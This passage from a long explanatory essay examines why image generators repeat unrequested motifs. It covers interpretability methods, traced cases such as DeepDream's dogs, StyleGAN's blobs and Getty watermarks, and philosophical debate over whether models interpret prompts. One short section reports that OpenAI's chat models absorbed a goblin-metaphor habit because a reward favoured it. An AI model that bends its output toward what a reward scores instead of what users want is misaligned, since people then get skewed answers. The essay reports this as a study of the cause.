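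The usual reply to these doubts is that researchers can test a label by changing the feature. Shabalin and colleagues added a feature's list of numbers to one area of the picture during the first five of seven denoising steps. This often changed the picture as expected from the label, but not for every prompt. A feature labelled "anime style" changed the picture for "A cartoon" and did nothing for "A person". The intervention showed that the label was too broad, which the matching pictures had not revealed. Subtracting features worked less well and could remove only small details.

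These examples don't include a success rate, but other researchers have measured the effect. In a comparison by Zaleska and colleagues, DiffLens, a method that steers Stable Diffusion with autoencoder features, reduced the distance from the target mix from 0.564 to 0.046 for gender and from 0.752 to 0.049 for age. For race, the distance fell only from 0.558 to 0.401. Shabalin and colleagues also describe earlier work by Surkov and colleagues, who trained autoencoders on several layers of SDXL Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL. Surkov and colleagues tested steering thoroughly and also made pictures from features alone.

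The features that Shabalin and colleagues discuss all correspond to things a viewer can see. A feature for freedom, if one exists, would be harder to label. It might be active in pictures of birds, broken chains and open gates, and a labelling model given only the pictures could reasonably label it "outdoor scenes". Giving the model the prompts as well would help. Another option is to train the autoencoder on the text encoder, as Kim and Ghadiyaram have done for SDXL Turbo and FLUX.1. Shabalin and colleagues think this is less likely to show the concepts the image network itself uses.

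### Asking questions about the activity

Researchers who use features still have thousands of labels to read. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a language model to answer ordinary questions about the activations. They recorded activations from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium partway through making a picture. A small network condensed the activations at 1,024 positions into 64 lists of numbers, each the same size as a word embedding in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers put these lists before a question, as if they were words, and trained both the small network and Llama to give the right answer.

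The system was trained on about 2.5 million questions and answers about 500,000 pictures. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, wrote them from the prompts and the finished pictures. Some questions were about details in the prompt, and others were about details the image model had added, such as the colour of a letter when the prompt was only "capital letter a". The system therefore learns to predict the finished picture from the image model's activity before the picture is finished, but not to report why the picture looks as it does.

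Yamamoto and colleagues checked this with 6,000 questions about 1,000 new pictures. The table shows the share of correct answers at step 6 of 28, when the picture is still very blurred.

| What the answering model received | Details in the prompt | Details not in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 12.2% | 35.9% |
| Activations from a different picture | 22.2% | 37.5% |
| The picture as it looks at step 6 (a separate vision model) | 24.0% | 43.5% |
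| The right activations | 55.3% | 66.6% |

More than half of the 66.6% could have come from guessing, since a model given only the question scored 35.9%. The rest must come from the activations. Access to the prompt doesn't explain the advantage, because the system also did better on details the prompt didn't request than a vision model given both the prompt and the blurred picture. The system may still infer some answers. If the activations show only that the scene is a hospital, Llama could use general knowledge about hospitals to guess that somebody is wearing scrubs. Yamamoto and colleagues point out that a wrong answer could mean either that the information is absent or that the system failed to read it.

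The features the system could read at each stage broadly match the results of prompt switching. Layout, lighting and viewpoint were already fairly readable at step 6, while textures and clothing became much more readable later. Colour improved the most, but it rose sharply between steps 6 and 13, so it also became readable in the first half. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is more convincing than either result alone. Sammani and colleagues cite another study that trained separate autoencoders for different steps and also found that layout forms early and the composition of objects settles around the middle.

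Yamamoto and colleagues then tested whether the answers could guide changes to the image model. They trained small additions to the model so that the system would answer "Pencil" when asked what medium a picture was in, and did the same for seven other attributes, including rain and watercolour. When the pictures could change only a little, 40.6% showed the intended attribute, compared with 16.8% for Concept Sliders, an existing method. When larger changes were acceptable, the figures were 81.2% and 75.8%. If the answers had depended on meaningless regularities in the numbers, optimising for them would probably not have produced pencil sketches.

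In a second test, the researchers looked for the parts of the network that affect a given attribute of a picture. They made pairs of pictures from the same noise, with prompts that differed in one attribute, such as whether a door was red or blue. They used the system's answers to rank 1,375 parts of the image model by how much each seemed to affect that attribute. Then they replaced the output of the top-ranked parts in one run with the output of the same parts in the other. Replacing four parts switched the attribute in 56.2% of cases, and replacing 32 switched it in 86.3%. When they replaced four or 32 parts chosen at random, the attribute switched in 7.5% and 12.5% of cases.

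An exchange of this kind is stronger evidence than adding a direction to the activations, because the exchanged values are ones the network produced in response to a normal prompt. Adding a direction strongly enough can put the network into a state it would never reach by itself, so it may show only that the direction *can* produce a pencil sketch.

Another AI model judged the results in all these tests, and nobody compared its judgments with people's. The researchers studied one image model. They trained the system separately for each of three steps, and each training run took about nine days on a single graphics processor. A system trained for one step was also less accurate at distant steps.

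All the attributes were visible, and the researchers told the question-writing model to leave out anything that depends on interpretation. At step 6 of generating a picture for "freedom", one could ask the system what is in the sky, but it hasn't been trained to answer whether the picture is about freedom.

Exchanging parts looks more promising for abstract words. A researcher could pair "a poster about freedom" with "a poster about justice", keep the noise the same, and find which parts, when exchanged, turn the bird into a pair of scales. Those parts would count as a state for freedom only if they also mattered for other wordings and other symbols of the idea. Finding such a state would not settle whether the model understands freedom.

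### Networks that are easier to explain

Researchers can also try to build a network whose calculations are easier to follow, rather than explain an ordinary one afterwards. Bernold, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) did this with the denoising network of Stable Diffusion 2.1 in *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks*. An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a constant. A B-cos unit adds no constant, and its output shrinks when the inputs and weights point in different directions. For any particular input *x*, all the layers together then amount to multiplying *x* by a single table of numbers, W(x). If *x* is the prompt, the output is a sum with one term for each word, which shows what each word contributed.

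Bernold and colleagues turned this into a relevance score. They added up a word's contributions over the whole picture, ignored the sign, and divided by the total for all the words. They trained the model on 100,000 captioned pictures of bananas, cats, goats, flamingos and penguins, at 64 by 64 pixels. "Flamingo" had an average relevance of 27.8%, and "a" had 3.0%. When they prompted the model for a shark, the picture didn't contain one, and "shark" had a relevance of 0.18%.

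Such a score could help with Midjourney's default images. If a made-up word such as "Greagoft" scored close to zero in a longer prompt, that would show that the model had practically ignored it. The score is useless for the prompt "freedom", because the only word in a prompt always gets 100%, whatever the picture shows. The sum also explains only the text's contribution. The starting noise affects the picture too, and relative to the words it acts like the constants that the design was meant to remove. Bernold and colleagues also found that their models made worse pictures than ordinary models did, so the developers of a commercial generator have little reason to adopt the design yet.

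### Separate tools and closed models

Prakash and colleagues describe research on the insides of image generators as fragmented. Most tools work on one component, such as the text encoder or individual attention heads, often at fixed layers or steps. Language-model researchers share software that works on many models, but their methods are hard to transfer because an image generator combines several networks and runs one of them repeatedly. Existing tools can also be misdescribed. Diffusion Lens follows concepts through the layers of the text encoder, but Prakash and colleagues say it follows them across denoising steps.

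The DreamReader toolkit lets researchers combine methods through one interface. Its developers also tried to carry a finding from one model to another. They found a direction for an attribute in a modified version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, trained a small network to translate that model's activations into those of the original, and applied the translated direction in the original. This worked in the examples they show, one of which turns a neutral picture of a child into a sad one. But the modified model is a slightly retrained copy of the original, so translating between Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1 would be a much harder test.

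A question like the one about the bird is harder to answer because the experiments used different models. Those on text encoders used Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Deep Floyd, those on open choices mainly used Stable Diffusion 1.5, and those on features and written answers used FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5. Together they don't follow any single picture from the word to the pixels. Researchers could now apply all of these methods to one model and one word, which would show whether the results point to the same cause.

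Outside researchers need an open model to study what happens inside an image generator. They can't record the activations of GPT-Image-2, which drew the birds, or of Midjourney or the program that produced Loab. Prompt switching can be done without reading activations, but it requires control over the denoising steps, which ordinary users of these services don't have. Researchers can look for an open model that draws the same bird, but it may do so for a different reason.

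## Recurring motifs whose cause was found

Nobody has traced the bird for "freedom" to its cause, but researchers have explained a few other recurring motifs, mostly in older or simpler systems. They had access to the network, its training data or both, but some of their explanations are still better supported than others.

### The dogs in DeepDream

*Inceptionism*, a Google blog post by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), described a way to make pictures with a network trained to sort photographs into categories. The user chooses an image and one of the network's layers. The program then repeatedly changes the image to strengthen whatever that layer responds to. If a cloud looks slightly like a bird, each pass makes it look more like one. The method became known as DeepDream, and the pictures people made with it were full of dogs.

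The usual explanation is the training data. The network had learned from a contest set of 1,000 categories taken from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. According to *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* (2020), dogs made up 12% of the set because the organisers chose dog breeds to test whether a system could tell very similar things apart. The post credits the explanation to one of ImageNet's creators.

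Networks trained on photographs of places or cars produce other motifs, which shows that the training pictures matter. But those networks differed from the original in all their categories, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the dog pictures. The dogs' share of the data also can't be the whole explanation, because the set included many household objects that rarely appear in DeepDream images. The post suggests these objects are rare because they have little in common visually, as with a saxophone and an umbrella, whereas all birds have eyes and beaks.

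This account is therefore accepted but doesn't rest on a controlled test. In 2012 the organisers replaced other categories with 90 dog breeds, so someone could train the same network on the earlier list and see whether the dogs faded. They could also train a version on all the dog pictures under the single label "dog". If the dogs faded in that version too, the likely cause would be the need to tell breeds apart, not the number of dog pictures.

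Mordvintsev and his co-authors also found that when they had a network produce dumbbells, the dumbbells came with arms attached. They guessed that the training photographs might never have shown a dumbbell without someone holding it, which anyone with those photographs could check.

### The blobs in StyleGAN

StyleGAN, a 2018 network from Nvidia, makes pictures of faces and other subjects without a text prompt. During training, it learns to make pictures that a second network can't distinguish from real photographs, while the second network learns to tell them apart. Yet most of StyleGAN's pictures contained a small blob like a water droplet, which the second network should have learned to detect.

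Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, examined the grids of activations inside the network. The blob first appeared in grids of 64 by 64 positions and grew stronger in the larger grids that followed, even when it was hard to see in the finished picture. They traced it to a normalisation step, which replaces each value x in a grid with

(x − μ) / σ,

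where μ is the grid's mean and σ its standard deviation. This erases any information about how strong one grid is compared with another. Karras and colleagues proposed that the network had learned to get round the step by producing a few enormous values in one place.

For example, suppose the ordinary values in a 64 by 64 grid have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If four of the 4,096 positions have a value of 100 instead, the standard deviation rises to about 3.3, and normalisation shrinks the ordinary values to 30% of their original size. If the four values are 200, the ordinary values shrink to 16%. The height of the spike could therefore control the size of all the other values in the grid.

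When Karras and colleagues removed the normalisation, the blobs disappeared. They also disappeared in the redesigned network, StyleGAN2, which adjusts for each grid's expected strength instead of its measured strength. Making only this change to the original StyleGAN hardly affected a standard measure of image quality (4.39 instead of 4.40, where lower is better). The full StyleGAN2, which includes several other changes, scored 2.84. Perhaps one in 1,000 pictures from the original StyleGAN had no blob, and these were badly corrupted, as one would expect if the network relied on the blob to set the strength of its signals.

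Tan, Wen and Yang (2021), in *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN*, disagreed about how the blobs begin. StyleGAN receives random noise for fine detail, and when they changed only this noise, the face stayed the same but the blob moved. They concluded that the noise starts the blob and normalisation then amplifies it. But in another of their experiments, a network trained without these noise inputs still produced blobs. The noise may therefore determine where a blob appears without being necessary for one to form.

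In that experiment, switching off the early-layer unit that was most active where the blob was made the blob move elsewhere in the picture. Someone who checked only the original spot would have thought this had removed the blob.

Both accounts give the normalisation step a central role, and a later case supports this. *Separating Content and Style for Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (2021) reports similar droplets in a different network that uses the same kind of normalisation, and proposes limiting the values entering that step.

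### Copies of training pictures

A diffusion model sometimes nearly copies a picture from its training data. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, searched for such copies in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training pictures and generated 500 images from each, a total of 175 million. Different seeds normally give different pictures, so they looked for captions where at least 10 of the 500 images were nearly identical. When they compared those images with the training data, 94 were copies by a strict measure of pixel distance, and inspection by eye raised the total to 109.

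An image that matches one particular photograph almost pixel for pixel is very unlikely to do so by chance. A recognisable picture of Barack Obama did not count as a match because it wasn't close to any single training photograph. The model must have learned his face from photographs, but comparing pixels can't show which ones.

Most of the copied pictures occurred at least 100 times in the training data. This alone is weak evidence that duplication causes copying, because the search began with duplicated pictures. The survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) reports that removing duplicates from training data reduced copying, which is better evidence. It also reports that the network's cross-attention fits certain tokens too closely, which may be where some copies arise.

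An image generator can reproduce a training picture that occurred only once. Imagen, a closed Google model, did this for 3 of the 500 most unusual pictures in its training data, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000 such pictures. Imagen also reproduced 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated pictures. Nasr and colleagues consider this a much higher rate than Stable Diffusion's, but their Stable Diffusion figure covers 350,000 pictures, most of them less heavily duplicated, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

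*Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that earlier methods for finding copies depend on extra information, such as captions or access to the training set. Someone who finds a strange face in a commercial generator's output usually has neither.

### Watermarks from stock photographs

Users of Stable Diffusion also got distorted versions of the grey watermark that the agency Getty Images puts on its photographs. One had asked for a "photo of two girls hugging", and another for a Japanese temple garden. The watermark is a recurring motif in the same sense as the women merged with birds in Midjourney's pictures, because it appeared for unrelated prompts that didn't request it.

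Stable Diffusion has generated images with Getty's watermark, and Getty sued Stability AI, the company behind the model. The High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) records that technical experts for both sides agreed that the watermark appeared because the model had trained on pictures containing it. They thought those pictures and their captions were probably diverse, since many copies of one watermarked picture would have led the model to reproduce the whole picture. They also thought it might be harder to find a prompt that produces a watermark than one that produces a copy of a training picture, because the watermark isn't tied to any one caption.

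The developers had tried to remove the cause by training version 1.2 without pictures that a program rated more than 50% likely to have a watermark, but watermarks still appeared. This doesn't count against the experts' explanation, because even good filters miss some pictures, and version 1.2 continued training from version 1.1, for which the court found no evidence of any filtering. A cleaner test would be to train two models from scratch, one with the filter and one without, and count the watermarks each produces from the same prompts.

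### Estimating the influence of training pictures

Researchers can find a copy just by comparing pictures. When a motif has no single original, they try to estimate how much each training picture influenced a given output, a task called training-data attribution. In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) define the influential pictures as those without which the model would not have produced the output.

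Retraining a model without each picture in turn would take far too long, so all the methods estimate the effect. Some look for training pictures whose embeddings are close to that of the output. Others calculate how a small change in the weight given to each picture would have altered the trained network. Serrà and colleagues use unlearning. They copy the model and train the copy to get worse at denoising the generated picture, while continuing to train it on the original data so that its general ability survives. They then check which training pictures the copy also handles less well. If L₁ is the original model's error on a training picture and L₂ is the copy's, the picture's score is the average of

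(L₂ − L₁) / (L₂ + L₁)

over 100 samples of noise. An error that rises from 0.10 to 0.12 gives a score of 0.09, while one that rises from 0.50 to 0.52 gives only 0.02. Both models receive the same noise, because otherwise random differences could hide the effect.

The method makes the model unlearn the output and finds the training pictures on which it then performs worse. It assumes that training the model without those pictures would have changed the output. Serrà and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't establish a causal relation, although earlier experiments found that the two effects are correlated.

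To test an estimate, researchers remove the highest-scoring pictures from the training data, retrain the model and generate again from the same seed. If the estimate is right, the output should change more than it does after they remove the same number of random pictures. This comparison is essential because when Serrà and colleagues removed a random 40% of the data and retrained from scratch, the same seeds still gave strikingly similar pictures.

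They report that their method clearly outperformed earlier ones on three collections of pictures, but the pictures were at most 64 pixels square, and they say that current methods in general are not reliable enough for practical use. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) applies the same kind of test to models that take text. Choosing training pictures by comparing their captions with the prompt worked better than choosing at random, but not well enough. Choosing pictures that look like the output can also fail, because removing them from the training data may not change the output.

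### Why a motif is harder to trace than a copy

Unlike a memorised photograph, which has one source, a motif may have thousands, none of which matters much by itself. Suppose a model is trained on 25,000 pictures captioned "freedom", of which 10,000 show birds, 7,500 crowds and 7,500 mountains. In the earlier guidance example, a model with these shares produced birds 81% of the time. If an attribution method correctly identified the 100 most influential bird pictures and researchers retrained the model without them, that figure would fall only to 80%. Removing 2,500 bird pictures instead would reduce it to a third, but researchers who had removed only 100 might wrongly conclude that the bird pictures had little effect.

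Researchers therefore need to study groups of pictures. *GUDA* (2026) estimates the influence of a whole group and checks the estimate against models trained without that group. The approach worked on small pictures in clearly separate groups. *GUDA* also tested it with text prompts, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 16 artistic styles. To save computation, the comparison models were not trained from scratch but were existing copies of Stable Diffusion trained further with one style left out. Stable Diffusion had already been trained on a great deal of art, so this test can't show what it would draw if it had never been trained on that style.

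Researchers also have to choose which groups of images to remove. If the bird that appears for "freedom" comes from a mixture of greeting cards, book covers and political posters, removing any one of these groups might make little difference.

### Goblins in ChatGPT's writing

A company can trace a scattered motif more easily than outsiders can, because it has the training records. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an example from text models. Its chat models had begun putting goblins and other creatures into their metaphors, and use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without creatures, and found that a reward used to train this personality gave higher scores to the answers with creatures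 in 76.2% of the datasets it examined.

Goblins also became more common without the personality, probably because later training reused text that the models had written. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and still showed the habit. The evidence that the reward caused the habit is strong, though a later model trained without it would test this more directly. Outsiders could have counted the goblins but had no way to see the reward.

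### Five requirements for an explanation

The image cases suggest that a full explanation of a motif should let researchers reproduce it, locate where it arises in the system, change it by intervention, trace it to data or design, and predict new cases.

| Requirement | DeepDream's dogs | StyleGAN's blobs | Near-copies | Watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for some prompts |
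| Locate | Only to the higher layers | Yes, from the 64 by 64 grids on | Partly, in cross-attention | No |
| Intervene | Only by changing all the training categories | Yes, by removing normalisation | Yes, by removing duplicates | Only with an imperfect filter |
| Trace | Accepted account | Yes, to the normalisation step | Yes, to particular pictures | Yes, by expert agreement |
| Predict | No controlled test | Partly, from a second network | Yes, from duplicated captions | No controlled test |

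The requirements don't matter equally in every case. An almost exact match to a training photograph is convincing even if nobody knows which layer produced it. An intervention can also identify the responsible step without explaining why it behaves as it does. In the farm study, for example, suppressing prompt rewriting caused the animals to appear indoors.

### How to study a figure like Loab

Suppose someone negates an invented phrase in an open model with public training data and gets a woman with red cheeks. Researchers could first generate 1,000 pictures from that prompt with new seeds, 1,000 from other negated phrases and 1,000 from an empty prompt. They would mix the pictures and ask people who don't know which prompt produced each one to pick out those of the woman. If she appeared in only three of the first thousand, the discovery was probably luck. If she appeared in 300 of them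 but almost never in the other sets, the effect would depend on that phrase. If she was equally common with every negated phrase but absent with the empty prompt, the cause would be something about negation. If she was common in all three sets, she would be an image the model produces by default.

The researchers could look for the cause by changing one component at a time while keeping the same seeds. If the woman disappeared when they switched samplers, they would look at how the original sampler handles negative weights. Otherwise, they could compare activations from runs with and without her, perhaps using a sparse autoencoder, to find a pattern that appears only when she does.

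Researchers would then suppress that pattern and generate images from new seeds. If the recurring red-cheeked woman disappeared while other women and red-cheeked people remained, the pattern would be specific to her. If every face came out damaged, the pattern would apply to faces in general. If another recurring stranger replaced her, the pattern might control only her appearance, while something earlier in the process made the model return a fixed figure. Researchers should check for this last possibility because switching off a unit in StyleGAN moved the blob in its images instead of removing it.

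Next, they would search the training data for her face. If they found the same photograph hundreds of times, they could retrain the model without it, and she should disappear. If they found no such photograph, they would have to propose groups of pictures that might be responsible, such as stills from horror films or medical pictures of skin conditions, and train a separate model without each group. They would also need two controls, one model trained with the same number of random pictures removed and one retrained on all the data. If she was missing from the model retrained on all the data, she was probably an accident of the first training run, and they couldn't attribute her absence from the other models to the removed groups.

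If the woman appeared in both controls but not when one group was missing, that group would be part of the cause. If she still appeared after every removal but disappeared after a change to the sampler or the normalisation, her case would resemble the StyleGAN blobs more than a memorised photograph. This stage would be expensive, as Nasr and colleagues put the cost of training one large diffusion model in the millions of dollars. The researchers could use smaller models, but the woman might not appear in them.

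Finally, before generating any test images, the researchers would write down which untried phrases should produce her, and whether a second model trained on the same pictures should be able to. If the predictions were right, the explanation would cover more than the case that suggested it. If they were wrong, it might still hold for one phrase in one model, but the researchers couldn't assume that similar figures elsewhere had the same cause.

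## Arguments over whether the models interpret prompts

Even if researchers traced the red-cheeked woman to a set of film stills and could predict which phrases would produce her, they could still disagree about whether the model had interpreted any of those phrases. Some of the disagreement is over the word "interpret", which can mean matching texts with fitting pictures, having an internal state for a concept, or grasping what a speaker meant. Philosophers also disagree about what it takes to have such a state or to grasp a meaning. Most of their arguments concern systems that produce text, and not all of them apply to systems that produce pictures.

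### The Chinese room and the octopus

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a locked room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Searle understands no Chinese, but he matches the shapes using the rulebook and passes back answers that a native speaker could have written. A computer running a program also handles symbols only by their form, so Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

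Searle's Chinese room argument is easy to adapt to an image generator, because a person could in principle do Stable Diffusion's calculations by hand, though it would take many lifetimes. Suppose Searle, who can't read Chinese, did them for the Chinese word for "freedom" and used the results to colour in a grid of squares. He would see that he had drawn a bird, but he still wouldn't know what the word meant.

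The best-known reply is that Searle is only one part of the room, and that if anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, rules and notes. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do everything in his head and still not understand Chinese. His critics can reply that he would then contain a second system that does. Neither side can prove its case from the story, which relies on our intuitions about a rulebook far larger than anyone has seen. Searle's argument also assumes that the room gives suitable answers, so it doesn't count against the claim that a model systematically maps texts to fitting pictures. Nor does it rule out internal patterns that cause those pictures, though Searle would deny that the patterns mean anything to the machine.

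In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a narrower argument about systems that learn from text alone. They define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, and they argue that nobody could work out such intentions from the words alone. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells their central story. Two castaways on neighbouring islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and replies to both castaways. The octopus knows nothing about coconuts, so its messages about them are connected only to other messages.

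Image generators learn from captioned pictures, which partly answers this objection. An octopus that received a photograph with each message could learn what coconuts look like, but it still wouldn't know why one of the castaways was asking for one. Captions carry some evidence of intentions, since somebody chose to write "freedom" under a photograph of a gull, but someone who types the word in a prompt may mean something else. Pictures don't answer Searle's argument, because they reach a network as numbers. He considered a robot with a camera and replied that its signals would reach the man in the room as more symbols.

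In *ChatGPT Creates Monsters*, Sukhareva (2026) also denies that the models interpret prompts, calling image generation an "illusion of understanding" and saying that the models have no intention to communicate. The claim about intention seems right for a bare diffusion model, but it doesn't settle whether a system can recognise someone else's intention. A court interpreter, for example, can translate a threat accurately without wanting to frighten anyone.

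### Judging a system by its behaviour

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought it was a mistake to look for understanding behind a system's behaviour. We can predict a chess program's moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, which is far easier than following its calculations. Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. If it reliably predicts a system's behaviour across many situations, he thought there was no further question about whether the system really has beliefs.

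On Dennett's view, whether a generator interprets prompts depends on how well we can predict its pictures by assuming that it is trying to give people what they mean. In the earlier example of a picture of freedom for a friend who has left a bad job, an illustrator who knew the story would probably avoid national flags and might draw someone walking out of an office. If ChatGPT's pictures fit such predictions across many requests, on this view we could say that it took the requests as the users meant them. The same assumption fails for a model that draws cars when the prompt says "without cars". We can predict that model's pictures better if we know which words and pictures go together in captions.

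The standard objection is that a system could behave well without understanding. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation and looks up the right one. Few people would say that this machine understands, or that a table with a suitable picture for every prompt does. Dennett's defenders can answer that no such table could exist, because there are far too many possible prompts, so a system that does well on prompts nobody has tried before must use a method more compact than a table. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't establish whether the method includes a state that represents freedom.

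### What could connect the numbers to the world

In their 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever start from externalism, the view that what words refer to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Someone who can't tell elms from beeches still refers to elms with the word "elm", because the word came to them through people who could. Cappelen and Dever argue that philosophers built these theories around human speakers, and that once we remove the details specific to humans, the theories allow the outputs of AI systems to have content too.

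A generator's pictures for "heron" could then be about herons because its training captions came from people writing about herons. Researchers who found a pattern of activity for herons would need to know both that history and the pattern's effects to say what the pattern stood for. But this kind of content doesn't require much of a system, since a heron printed on a tea towel also depicts a heron because of facts outside the towel.

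Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that people call grounding. In the first four, a word's representation is linked to sights and movements stored in the same system, to other words, to a database, or to a shared understanding that two speakers reach in conversation. They argue that these four kinds connect representations only with other representations. The fifth, referential grounding, connects a representation with the thing it represents, and they think only this kind gives a system's states a meaning of their own.

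Referential grounding requires a causal link that carries information and a history of learning or selection that gives the state a function. The causal link can be indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them about it. The function makes error possible. Neurons that evolved to detect edges are in error when they fire and there is no edge, whereas smoke carries information about fire but can't be mistaken because it has no such function.

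Coelho Mollo and Millière think that CLIP meets the first requirement but not the second, because it was trained to match captions with pictures whether or not the captions were true. By contrast, human feedback that rewards true answers gives some language models a standard that depends on the world. They therefore conclude that a model trained only on text may have grounded states, while CLIP and DALL-E 2 are "poor candidates".

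Their discussion of games gives critics a reply. They suggest that a language model trained on lists of moves may acquire the function of predicting legal moves, because learning the rules is the most efficient way to predict the text. Similarly, CLIP might have to learn what herons look like to match captions with photographs. However, a game's rules determine which moves are legal, whereas CLIP's training would count a stork mislabelled "heron" as a correct match.

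The conclusion may also not hold for newer generators. If a developer trains a model on people's ratings of how well pictures match prompts, raters will mark down a picture of a stork for the prompt "heron". For "freedom", the ratings could only reflect which pictures people accept. A prompt is also an instruction, so a picture can succeed without being true, and Coelho Mollo and Millière leave open whether such success could ground a state. They say that grounded states would not be enough for understanding. If they are wrong about CLIP, its states can stand for things in the world, but it would not follow that CLIP grasps what a user meant.

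### Translation from words to pictures

Semiotics, the study of signs, can describe image generation in a way that doesn't depend on what a machine understands. *For a Semiotic Approach to Generative Image AI* (D'Armenio, Dondero and colleagues, 2025) treats it as intersemiotic translation, or translation from one kind of sign into another, as when a director turns a novel into a film. Pictures are more specific than words, so the translation always adds details that the prompt lacks, such as the exact shade in a picture of "a yellow page".

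An unrequested detail is therefore not in itself a sign that something went wrong. Some additions, however, go beyond what any picture needs. When D'Armenio and colleagues asked Midjourney for "a saturated yellow next to a desaturated yellow", two of the four pictures showed a woman's face. A request for three geometric objects produced a human hand. The difference between words and pictures explains why the yellow has a particular shade, but not why a face appears with it. D'Armenio and colleagues attribute these additions to a tendency towards recognisable figures, but that describes the results without identifying their cause.

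They also asked each program 50 times for three vertical white lines on a black background. Midjourney drew the right lines in 33 pictures, though most of these had extra effects such as a painted texture. DALL-E drew them in eight. They conclude overall that DALL-E gives users more control over composition, but this result is evidence against that.

In their most interesting case, the prompt "a dog without a tail" gave dogs with clearly visible tails. When they used Midjourney's separate command for excluding things, Midjourney placed the dog so that its tail was outside the frame. They call this rather "clever", because photographers also leave things out by framing. But simple subtraction could produce the same result, because steering away from pictures of tails would favour close-ups of dogs' heads.

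D'Armenio and colleagues treat the translation as joint work by people, programs and training data. The understanding might come entirely from the people, so their account avoids the objection that a translator has to understand the original. It supports the claim that generators map texts to pictures systematically, but it is neutral on the generators' internal states and on whether they grasp a speaker's meaning. Because the researchers studied whole services, including any prompt rewriting, they also can't say which part does the translating.

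### Drawing against habit

The computer scientist Ernest Davis has collected requests that anyone can understand but that few pictures match, such as a rabbit with four ears. If a system draws two ears, it has probably relied more on how rabbits usually look than on the words. In November, Davis gave ChatGPT 17 requests, most of them of this kind, for *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (Davis, 2024). ChatGPT generally had three tries at each request, and Davis told it what was wrong after each failure. He repeated all 17 requests in July for a report with the same title (Davis, 2025).

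| Request | November 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbit with four ears | Wrong three times | Right first time |
| Rabbit with human ears | Wrong three times | Right second time |
| Violin with strings but no bridge | Wrong three times | Right first time |
| Aeroplane with eagle's wings | Wrong three times | Wrong three times |
| Bicycle with no wheels | Wheels each time | Chain still wrong at the third try |

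Davis counted 11 failures in the first run. Four of those requests failed again, and a new request, for a bicycle with both pedals visible, also failed. The other seven succeeded, and no request went from success to failure. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all seven would go the same way only once in 64 such comparisons. However, one person judged the pictures, and each run used a single conversation per request.

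Both reports call the system ChatGPT-4o, but OpenAI replaced the image model inside ChatGPT between the two runs. The old image model seems to have been the weak part in the first run, because the language model interpreted some of Davis's requests correctly but the pictures didn't match. ChatGPT wrote that the violin's strings were lying flat against the body, as they would without a bridge, but the picture still showed a bridge. Asked to colour "the parts that hold things" purple, it correctly named the hands but coloured much of the figure purple.

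Marcus and Davis concluded in *Don't Ride This Bike!* from the 2024 failures that relating language to the visual world reliably might need "altogether new approaches to learning language". The July results weaken that case, though OpenAI hasn't said enough about the new model to show whether its approach was new. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports a similar improvement on five prompts, such as an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. The best model of June 2022 got none of them right, and ChatGPT got all five right in June 2025. The blog's writer argues that real understanding is just matching deeper patterns. He also found that ChatGPT failed on a prompt that combined a fox, a ball, a newspaper headline, and a raven with a key.

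Marcus replies in *ChatGPT's “powerful new image engine”* that a system which puts a tandem bicycle's gears and brakes in impossible places doesn't understand what the parts do. He admits that the average person couldn't draw the diagram either. Someone who doesn't know where the brakes go can still understand a request for a bicycle, so such errors show missing knowledge about bicycles more than a failure to interpret the prompt.

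As of May 2026, Davis's list of his tests, *Reports on Informal Experiments*, included no later rerun. *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can't Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want* describes an informal test in which Keleher asked for a spider missing its left front leg and got one missing a different leg. Another user later got the right spider after a few attempts.

*Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test with 1,092 scenarios, each in three versions. The first follows real-world laws. The second changes a law and describes the visible result. For example, a prompt might say that gravity pulls sideways and that an apple flies to the left. The third changes the law but doesn't describe the result, so the model has to work it out. All 14 models scored lower when the law changed. The table shows the scores of four of them, with Gemini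 3 Pro as the judge.

| Model | Real law | Changed law, result described | Changed law only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
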